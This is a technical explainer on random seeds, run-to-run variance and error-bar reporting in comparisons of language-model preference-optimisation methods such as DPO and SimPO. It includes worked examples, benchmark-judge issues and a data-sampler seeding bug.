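# Random seeds and run-to-run variance in comparisons of preference-optimisation methods for language models

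## Preference optimisation and what a comparison of methods measures

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of a language model, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers have proposed many loss functions since 2023, and a paper that proposes a new one normally contains a table in which the new method scores a few points above its predecessors on a chat benchmark. Each score depends on a training run, a fixed set of prompts and, in most cases, a second language model that judges the answers.

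### From answer pairs to a trained model

Preference optimisation starts from an SFT checkpoint, the saved weights of a model after supervised fine-tuning. Researchers sample several answers to each prompt in a collection, and people or a scoring model pick a better and a worse one. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had the SFT model generate five answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate scoring model rated them, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers formed the pair. Training went through the pairs once, in batches of 128. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that shrinks as the model favours the preferred answers more.

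The most widely used loss is that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That procedure first fits a reward model, which gives every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption: the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(difference of their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best model under this trade-off determines the reward:

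$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalising term Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. The separate reward model then becomes unnecessary, and the loss needs only probabilities from the two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat{r}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

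Here y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected one. 𝒟 is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the whole answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the same quantity for the reference model. A larger value of the constant β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. r̂(y) is the implicit reward of an answer.

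Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), the method of Meng and colleagues, keeps the outer form and changes the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat{s}(y_w) - \hat{s}(y_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad \hat{s}(y) = \beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here ŝ(y) is SimPO's implicit reward, |y| is an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and γ is a target margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. SimPO has no reference model, so β only scales the reward difference, and its usual values (2.0 to 2.5) are not comparable with DPO's (0.01 to 0.1 in the same paper).

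An invented example shows how DPO and SimPO differ. The preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120 under the model and −125 under the reference model. The rejected answer has 60 tokens and log-probabilities of −90 and −88. With β = 0.1, DPO gives the answers implicit rewards of 0.5 and −0.2, and the difference of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.40. SimPO does not use the reference model. It divides each log-probability by the answer's length, which gives −1.2 per token for the preferred answer and −1.5 for the rejected one. With β = 2, the difference in rewards is 0.6, which is 0.4 below a margin of γ = 1, so the loss is 0.91. Without the division by length, the preferred answer would score lower than the rejected one only because it is longer.

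Meng and colleagues argued that average log-probability is the better reward because it approximates what guides the model when it generates text. After DPO training, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly had the opposite order in average log-probability. They tested SimPO's length normalisation and margin by removing each in turn on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate (explained below) fell from 21.5 to 11.9 without length normalisation and to 16.8 without the margin. They also added length normalisation to DPO, which raised its win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 on the same model, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral. These results suggest that the benefit of a component depends on the model and data it is used with, although there is only one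 score for each combination.

### How the benchmarks score a model

Chat answers have no single correct form, so the usual benchmarks use a strong language model as judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how one of these, AlpacaEval 2, works. It has 805 instructions, and the model under test and a baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

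Such judges tend to favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues could move the baseline model's own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by instructing it to be concise or detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which the same instructions moved only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The LC win rate has become the main result reported in this literature.

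Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 harder prompts selected from 200,000 real user queries. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and a statistical model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. The original version does not control for answer length. MT-Bench has only 80 multi-turn questions, and its judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's answer.

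The three benchmarks differ greatly in how well they tell models apart. Li and colleagues compared twenty leading models of early 2024 and found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 22.6% on MT-Bench. These shares would presumably be lower for models trained from one checkpoint on the same data, because such models lie closer together.

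Exact-match tests need no judge. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 school mathematics problems in its test set. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and similar papers strip the formatting from an answer and count it as correct if its final number matches the reference. Researchers mostly use such tests to check whether preference optimisation has damaged a model. In the SimPO paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 68.7% on GSM8K before preference optimisation, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO.

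### The same benchmarks in 2026

Papers from 2026 still report these benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) and *AdaDPO* (2026) use all three chat benchmarks, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as its primary measure. Some authors have become more careful with small gaps. For example, *AdaDPO* reports MT-Bench scores of 8.03 for its method and 8.01 for DPO, and draws no conclusion from the difference.

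Most earlier scores, however, depend on a judge that OpenAI has since retired, the GPT-4 Turbo version gpt-4-1106-preview. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date. Arena-Hard now has a version 2.0, but it cannot simply be swapped in for the original. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it contains 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rescore the Llama-3-8B checkpoints that the SimPO team had released. The first column below holds the original scores, and the other two hold the new ones.

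| Checkpoint | Version 0.1, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Version 0.1, GPT-4.1 as judge | Version 2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The SFT checkpoint, last in the original column, comes first in both new ones. A rise from 3.3 to 26.4 on the same prompts is large enough that something besides the judge may have changed, and Qu and colleagues conclude only that the old and new results may not be comparable. They dropped Arena-Hard and kept AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. But AlpacaEval 2 is open to the same problem, because its standard judge was the same retired model. A win rate is meaningful only for a particular judge and baseline, so a comparison of methods needs to use the same judge and baseline for every method.

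### What a results table claims

The SimPO paper's main table became a model for many later ones. It covers four settings, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B each tested once from an SFT checkpoint that the team trained itself ("Base") and once from the publisher's instruction-tuned model ("Instruct"). By length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the best baseline in three of the settings was R-DPO, a DPO variant with a length penalty.

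| Setting | DPO | Best baseline | SimPO | Lead over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 17.4 (R-DPO) | 21.5 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 (R-DPO) | 32.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 18.2 (DPO) | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 (R-DPO) | 44.7 | 3.6 |

This is the source of the paper's main claim, that SimPO beats the best baseline by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of every baseline and reported its best result, which was more care than many earlier papers had taken. SimPO also led in all four settings, which is better evidence than a lead in one. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, however, SimPO and DPO had identical scores in all four settings. When the team later relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger scoring model, SimPO reached 53.7 on the LC win rate and DPO 48.2, but the two tied at 47.5 on the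 raw win rate. The team remarked that a strong starting model and better data make the algorithms harder to tell apart.

Other groups have since trained the same methods in much the same way, but have not always reproduced the gaps between them. Qu and colleagues followed the SimPO recipe for Llama-3-Base with their own SFT checkpoint. They report 19.7 for SimPO and 19.2 for DPO, a gap of 0.5 points compared with 3.8 in the original table. They used one learning rate for all methods, whereas Meng and colleagues had searched for the best rate for each, so tuning may account for part of the change. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduced SimPO on the relabelled data and obtained 51.9, compared with 53.7 in the original. The same table lists 49.0 for its new method and 48.2 for DPO, a score copied from the SimPO paper. This 0.8-point lead is less than half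 the 1.8-point difference between the reproduced and published SimPO scores.

Leads of this size are common. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a top LC win rate of 26.57, 0.66 points above SimPO's 25.91. The earlier scores of 53.7 and 51.9, from a model and dataset with the same names, are more than 25 points higher. That gap almost certainly comes from a different training or evaluation set-up, not from chance. Absolute scores therefore carry over poorly from one paper to the next, and a fair comparison is possible only between methods that one team trained and scored together.

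### One method, several runs

A *run* is one complete training of a model with one method, from a fixed starting checkpoint to a final one. The *training seed* is the number that fixes the random choices during training, mainly the order of the data. Two runs by the same team with the same method, data and settings but different seeds produce slightly different models with somewhat different scores.

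Two numbers describe a group of runs. The *mean* x̄ is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs n. The *standard deviation* states how far single runs typically lie from that mean:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Take two invented methods, A and B, with three runs each and the LC win rate as the score.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
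|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 44.8 | 41.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 1.8 |
| Method B | 42.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 1.5 |

For method A, the deviations from the mean are 1.8, −1.8 and 0. Their squares add up to 6.48, dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 3.24, and the square root, 1.8, is the standard deviation. B leads by one point on average, but a team that trained each method only once, with seed 1, would have reported a 2.3-point lead for A. With seed 2, it would have reported a 4.3-point lead for B, about the size of the leads in the SimPO table. A leads in three of the nine possible pairings of one A run with one B run.

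When SimPO scores 22.0 and DPO 18.2, the gap could come from the loss function or from variation between runs, and a table with one score per method doesn't let a reader tell which. If runs of one method typically differed by a tenth of a point, variation between runs would not explain a four-point lead, but if they differed by two points, a single run per method would settle very little. These spreads are made up, and real ones may be smaller.

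## What a random seed changes and what it leaves fixed

How much two runs differ depends on what they share. Runs that start from the same SFT checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs have more in common than runs by two teams that each made their own. Papers also use "seeds" for different kinds of repeated run. In some, the seed changed the order of the training data, in others it changed only the generated answers, and in one documented case it changed almost nothing.

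### Sources of variation, from the checkpoint to the score

Some variation arises before preference optimisation starts. Repeating SFT with another seed would give a checkpoint with slightly different weights. Sampling the answers again would produce different preference pairs, and human labellers may disagree about which answer is better. In most papers, every run uses the same checkpoint and the same pairs.

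During training, the program shuffles the pairs and groups them into batches. The order matters because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. One example moves it halfway towards 1, and another moves it halfway towards −1. In this order the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25, whereas in the reverse order it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

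Two further random choices occur only in some set-ups. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training two small matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to them. Standard implementations fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is therefore zero at first and every run starts with the same behaviour, but the first update to B depends on A, so runs with different initial values of A drift apart. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Many current language models are trained without it, but LoRA set-ups often include it.

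Even two runs with the same seed can differ. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. If the order of additions changes between runs, the tiny differences that result can grow over hundreds of updates. For this reason, Bethard (2022) warned in *We need to talk about random seeds* that a fixed seed does not guarantee replication.

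The remaining sources of variance are in the evaluation. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. If the model samples instead, it draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so a new decoding seed gives new answers. A judge model may rate the same answer differently on a second request. The results also depend on which prompts the benchmark's makers chose.

### Why data order is often all that remains

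A seed can set a network's initial weights, its dropout and the make-up of its batches, as Bethard explains. It affects less in full fine-tuning, which updates every weight of an existing model. The initial weights come from the SFT checkpoint, the preference pairs come from a fixed file, and the reference model in DPO is a frozen copy of the checkpoint. Without dropout, the weights and the pairs in a batch fully determine the loss, so the seed controls only how the data is shuffled. It does not control hardware rounding. With LoRA, the seed normally also sets the random initial values in the matrix A and any dropout.

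Studies of other kinds of training therefore often include more sources of variation under the same name. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined five sources within the training procedure: the sampling of the dataset, random alterations of the examples, initial weights, dropout and data order. To isolate each source's contribution, the researchers drew 200 seeds for it and kept the other sources fixed. They separately measured variation from the automatic search for good settings, such as the learning rate.

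*Signal and Noise* (2025) also separates the effect of initial weights from that of data order, and adds a third source of variation, the point at which training stops. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so the paper averages the last few checkpoints of each run before computing the standard deviation across runs. If a team scores only the final checkpoint, the spread between its runs also includes this fluctuation.

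Bethard considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the seed, because each method represents a family of models that also differ in other settings. A footnote makes an exception for cases where researchers can vary only the data order. Preference optimisation falls outside that exception because researchers can also vary the learning rate, β and γ. Repeating runs with different seeds shows only how two methods compare at one fixed choice of settings for each.

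### Adding up the variances

If the sources act independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. For the score of one run:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2_{\text{up}} + \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dec}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}$$

- σ²_up ("upstream") is the variance that new SFT checkpoints and new preference pairs would cause.
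- σ²_train is the variance between runs from one checkpoint on one set of pairs.
- σ²_dec is the variance of the benchmark score when the same model answers all the prompts again, and k is the number of times it does so.
- σ²_judge is the variance when the judge rates the same answers again, and j is the number of ratings.
- σ²_prompt is the variance of the expected result from one prompt to another, and m is the number of prompts.

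Independence means, for example, that a lucky data order doesn't change the chance of lucky decoding. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) derives a similar decomposition for evaluations with language models. It assumes independent random effects that average to zero and includes terms for interactions between pairs of sources. The formula above omits these interactions, which is a simplification, since one data order may help with coding prompts and hurt with letter writing, and a model that spreads probability over many answers will have more decoding noise than one that concentrates it on a few.

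The prompt term is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model wins on 45% of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, and each prompt is a clear win or loss that would not change on a repeat. The variance for one prompt is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the standard error of the win rate is √(0.2475/805) = 0.0175, or about 1.75 percentage points. Another 805 prompts of the same kind would typically give a win rate about that far from the model's long-run average, even with the same weights and judge. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities instead of clear wins, so the actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller.

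With random decoding, part of the 0.2475 variance comes from the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the model's win probability is 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, which again averages 0.45. Each half lies 0.35 from the average, so the data variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. The prediction variance is the mean of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.125. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. The standard error falls from 1.75 points with one answer to 1.38 with four, and it cannot fall below 1.23 with any number of answers.

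Now suppose a team trains n runs from the same checkpoint and pairs, and averages their scores on the same prompts. If each run has its own decoding and judging, the variance of the mean is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{up}} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dec}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{j}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}$$

More runs shrink only the terms in brackets. In a comparison of two methods, however, much of the rest can cancel. If both methods are tested on the same prompts, unusually hard prompts lower both scores and affect the difference less. A weak shared SFT checkpoint may likewise lower both scores.

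| Source | Shrinks with more runs? | Cancels between two methods? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint and preference pairs | No | Partly, if both methods use the same ones |
| Data order, LoRA start, dropout, hardware | Yes | No, or only partly if the runs share a seed |
| Decoding | Yes, and with more answers per prompt | No |
| Randomness of the judge | Yes, and with more ratings | No |
| Choice of prompts | No, only with more prompts | Partly, if both methods answer the same ones |

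The example above shows the size of the effect. Two methods have the same chance of winning on any given prompt, each gives one answer per prompt, and training contributes an invented standard deviation of 1 point. The calculation leaves out the judge and the upstream term. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points if each method answers its own set of prompts and 1.0 point if they share one set. With a single run per method on shared prompts, it is 2.3 points. In practice, sharing prompts reduces the error by less than this, because some prompts suit one method better than the other.

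Researchers can estimate a source of variance separately only if they repeat the step that produces it. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much rewording questions changes scores, but it uses only one model response per wording of each question. Its estimate of the effect of wording therefore includes any variation between responses to the same wording, and the paper treats the estimate as an upper bound.

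The formula excludes some choices because they are not random draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* puts temperature, model and scoring method in this group. If a judge model gives higher scores to a certain style, running it ten times averages out the inconsistency in its scores but not this bias. Researchers can detect the bias only by repeating the evaluation with another judge.

### Three seeds with one score

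Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a training seed can have no effect. Li compared DPO, SimPO and other methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs used oxRL, a framework with the same data-loading, training and evaluation code for every method. For the preference methods, Li trained the models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K training problems, then tested them on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with greedy decoding. The main comparison used full fine-tuning for models with up to 3 billion parameters. This design removes nearly every source of variation except data order.

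The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% (675 correct answers) after DPO with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456. Three different models could easily have similar scores, but identical scores are improbable. SFT and the other preference methods also repeated their scores exactly at almost every model size.

The cause was DistributedSampler, a component of PyTorch, the software library underneath the framework. When several GPUs train one model together, DistributedSampler gives each its own share of the data. Every process (normally one per GPU) must shuffle the dataset in the same way, since otherwise some examples would go to two GPUs and others to none. The sampler therefore has its own seed, separate from the program's general random state. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* gives the default seed as 0 and instructs users to set the same number in all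 processes. In a copy of the code in Debian's source archive, the sampler begins the shuffle by creating a new random generator and seeding it with its own seed plus the number of the current epoch (one pass through the data).

oxRL did not pass the training seed on to the sampler. Whether Li chose 42, 123 or 456, the sampler used 0 and put the data in the same order. Every run started from the same weights, and the arithmetic on the GPU was repeatable, so the runs went through identical updates and ended with identical models. Li had three scores per method but, in effect, only one run. A standard deviation of zero from such runs makes any gap between methods look certain.

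Passing the training seed to the sampler when the program creates it fixes the problem. After Li did this, the same three seeds gave DPO three different scores, all below 51.18%. Li calls the problem a hidden bug in DistributedSampler and thinks it has probably affected other studies, but names none. PyTorch documents the default seed, so the mistake lies more in the code that calls the sampler than in the sampler itself.

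Two of Li's results do not fully fit this explanation. With IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, the smallest model scored 34.65% with two seeds and 34.19% with the third, a difference of six problems. Data order cannot account for this difference, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the hardware. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, and those with a reported spread also had a spread of zero. If the seed had changed the random numbers in LoRA's matrix A, the trained models should have differed. Perhaps the seed did not affect the adapter either, but Li does not discuss this.

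The sampler's formula causes another problem in runs of more than one epoch. It adds the epoch number to the seed, so a three-epoch run with seed 1 shuffles with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a run with seed 2 shuffles with 2, 3 and 4. The two runs share two of their three orders, though at different stages of training. Widely spaced seeds such as Li's avoid this overlap. The program must also call `set_epoch` at the start of each epoch, or the order will be the same in every epoch.

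### How to check that a seed took effect

The most direct check is to record which examples appear in the first few batches of each run. The lists should differ between seeds and match when a seed is repeated. This takes a few seconds and would have exposed the fault in oxRL before any training.

A second check is to compare training losses, preferably from later in the run. At the start of DPO training, the model and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for any batch. Equal first losses are therefore not evidence that two runs are identical. The learning rate also often starts near zero, which keeps the loss close to log 2 for several steps. SimPO has no reference model, and its loss depends on the batch from the first step.

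The strongest evidence of whether the seed affected the model comes from comparing hashes of the final weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and for practical purposes equal hashes mean equal data. If two seeds lead to the same hash, the seed had no effect on the model. The hash should cover only the weights, because a checkpoint file may also contain the date or the seed itself. Different hashes are less conclusive, since hardware rounding alone can cause them. But if a second run with the same seed matches the first and a run with another seed does not, the seed caused the difference.

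Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these checks. Li's smallest model scored 33.97% after both SFT and DPO, although the two methods train on different losses. In a separate sweep of 20 loss functions, 12 had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds, but accuracy varied between seeds for all 20. Identical models should give identical answers with greedy decoding. Li does not explain why accuracy varied when the final loss did not. Comparing hashes of the checkpoints would show whether the models or the evaluations differed.

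### Decoding seeds in place of training seeds

In other papers the seeds have an effect, but only after training. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), which scores an answer by how far it falls short of the best available one. Their main results use greedy decoding. In an appendix on statistical reliability, they evaluated seven methods on five mathematics benchmarks with seeds 41 to 45. These seeds changed only the sampling of answers, at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens. The team trained with LoRA and a dropout rate of 10%, so new training seeds could have changed the data order, the adapter's initial weights and the dropout, but they kept all three fixed.

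The table below shows part of the results, with standard deviations over the five decoding seeds. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and RPO adds an SFT term to the DPO loss.

| Model | Method | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH, sampled | AMC23, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DPO | 77.33 | 76.09 ± 0.88 | 48.92 ± 0.36 | 25.00 ± 3.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RPO | 69.07 | 63.23 ± 0.97 | 48.02 ± 0.48 | 22.50 ± 3.06 |
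| Qwen3-1.7B | KTO | 79.68 | 79.42 ± 0.92 | 53.98 ± 0.37 | 30.00 ± 3.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePO | 80.52 | 79.33 ± 0.88 | 52.59 ± 0.45 | 33.00 ± 4.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO | 87.87 | 87.66 ± 0.91 | 56.31 ± 0.23 | 35.50 ± 5.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | RPO | 90.30 | 79.39 ± 0.66 | 60.54 ± 0.42 | 41.50 ± 4.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | KTO | 90.83 | 91.74 ± 0.27 | 66.69 ± 0.27 | 43.50 ± 6.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | RePO | 90.60 | 89.37 ± 0.18 | 63.82 ± 0.43 | 38.00 ± 8.55 |

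Much of the difference between the columns comes from the number of problems in each benchmark. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and its decoding noise is well below one point for all seven methods. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, and their standard deviations range from 3 to almost 9 points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that their comparisons are robust to variability from sampling, and the data support this for several benchmarks. On GSM8K, the smaller RePO model leads the smaller DPO model by 3.2 points, several times the decoding noise in either mean. This shows that one trained RePO model is better on these problems than one trained DPO model. None of these standard deviations includes σ²_train, so it is unknown how much the lead would change if the team trained both models again.

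The two GSM8K columns also show that the choice between greedy decoding and sampling can affect scores more than the choice of decoding seed. With the larger model, RPO is 2.4 points above DPO under greedy decoding and 8.3 points below it under sampling. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowers RPO's score by about 11 points, while its standard deviation over decoding seeds is 0.66.

Few papers measure decoding and training noise side by side. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) does so for CANON, a method for improving a model's mathematics without answer labels. The researchers evaluated fixed checkpoints with three decoding seeds, averaging 32 answers per problem. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30. Across three independent training runs, it was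 0.3 points. Three values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but here decoding noise was at least as important as training noise, even after heavy averaging. With one answer per problem, decoding noise would be about √32, or 5.7, times as large.

When researchers evaluate training runs with sampling, decoding noise also adds to the spread in scores between runs. If they score each run once, the observed variance is σ²_train + σ²_dec, and on a small benchmark most of it may come from decoding. To estimate the training variance, they need to evaluate at least some checkpoints several times, calculate the decoding variance from the repeated scores, and subtract it.

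### Runs that share an earlier stage

Changing the training seed can also miss an important source of variance if every run starts from the same intermediate model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in three stages. It first learned new facts, then learned to judge whether it could answer a question, and finally practised judging and answering together through reinforcement learning. The last stage depends on the earlier ones much as preference optimisation depends on SFT.

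Fu and colleagues ran the first two stages with four seeds and tested the models on the same 1,000 questions. Accuracy was 69.9%, 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. All three runs of the final stage started from a model with 69.9% accuracy, the same score as the best of the four. They reached 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Fu and colleagues state that the 1.0-point spread is conditional on the shared starting point and does not measure how much the full procedure varies.

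If differences from the first two stages carried over fully to the end, complete repetitions would have a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.0²) = 1.9 points, almost twice the 1.0 for the final stage alone. This is only a rough estimate, because the final stage might even out some of these differences and because much of the 1.6 comes from a single high score.

With the same figures, varying more sources at once reduces the standard error of the mean for a claim about the whole procedure. It is √(1.6² + 1.0²/3) = 1.7 points for three runs from one shared start, and 1.9/√3 = 1.1 points for three runs that each repeat all the stages. The second design requires running the early stages two more times. In a preference-optimisation study, that would mean a new SFT checkpoint, and possibly new preference pairs, for each seed.

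## What the figure after the plus-minus sign means

Papers that report repeated runs usually give a mean and a second figure after a plus-minus sign, for example 49.08 ± 0.61. The second figure may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and it may measure variation across training runs, decoding seeds or benchmark prompts. Some tables omit this information, although for the same three runs the largest of the possible figures is more than four times the smallest.

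### Four ways to describe three runs

After fixing the fault in the data sampler, Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five methods, using three seeds for each. The three DPO models solved 654, 652 and 636 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%), a mean of 49.08%.

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest, here 1.36 points. It is easy to understand but tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the range averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten, so ranges from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

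The *standard deviation* measures how much single runs vary. Here the squared deviations from the mean add up to 1.11, so the standard deviation is √(1.11/2) = 0.75. Extra runs make this estimate more reliable but do not shrink it towards zero.

The *standard error* measures the uncertainty in the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.75/√3 = 0.43, so it shrinks with more runs.

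The *95% confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for the long-run mean, the average that DPO would reach over endlessly many runs of the same kind:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here x̄ is the mean, s is the standard deviation and t is a multiplier. If the true standard deviation were known, the multiplier would be 1.96. With few runs, s is often too small by chance, and a larger multiplier from the t distribution compensates for this. For three runs the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval is 49.08 ± 1.85, or 47.2 to 50.9. If many teams each trained three models and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run mean. This assumes that the runs are independent and the scores are roughly normally distributed.

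The table below compares the figures Li could have printed after the plus-minus sign for these runs. The last column gives the probability, under the same assumptions, that the range given by the mean plus or minus the figure contains the long-run mean.

| Figure after the plus-minus sign | Value | Contains the long-run mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.43 | 58% |
| Standard deviation, dividing by n | 0.61 | 71% |
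| Standard deviation, dividing by n − 1 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 0.84 | 81% |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 1.85 | 95% |

A common shortcut is to treat the mean plus or minus about two standard errors as a 95% interval. This works well with thirty runs, but with three runs the interval misses the long-run mean almost one time in five.

None of these figures includes the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which for a single model is about √(0.49 × 0.51/1319), or 1.4 points.

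### Dividing by n or by n − 1

Li reports 0.61 for these runs, a figure that comes from dividing the sum of squares by n = 3 instead of n − 1 = 2.

The standard deviation is calculated with n − 1 because the deviations are measured from the mean of the same few runs. The sum of squared deviations from that mean is never larger than the sum from the long-run mean, so dividing by n underestimates the variance on average. Dividing by n − 1 corrects this. Dividing by n would be right if the three runs were the only ones of interest, but a comparison of methods is about runs that nobody has trained yet. Using n instead of n − 1 lowers the standard deviation by 29% with two runs, 18% with three, 11% with five and 5% with ten.

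Li's paper contains both versions of the standard deviation. Its main results table gives a spread of 0.61 for DPO and 0.57 for SGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that trains on answers the model generates during training. SGRPO's three scores were 57.47, 57.92 and 58.61, and only division by n − 1 gives 0.57. The table below gives the spreads for all six methods, calculated the same way.

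| Method, 1.5B model | Mean | Printed spread | Standard deviation (n − 1) | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | ± 1.43 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 | ± 1.80 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | ± 0.68 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 | ± 5.38 |
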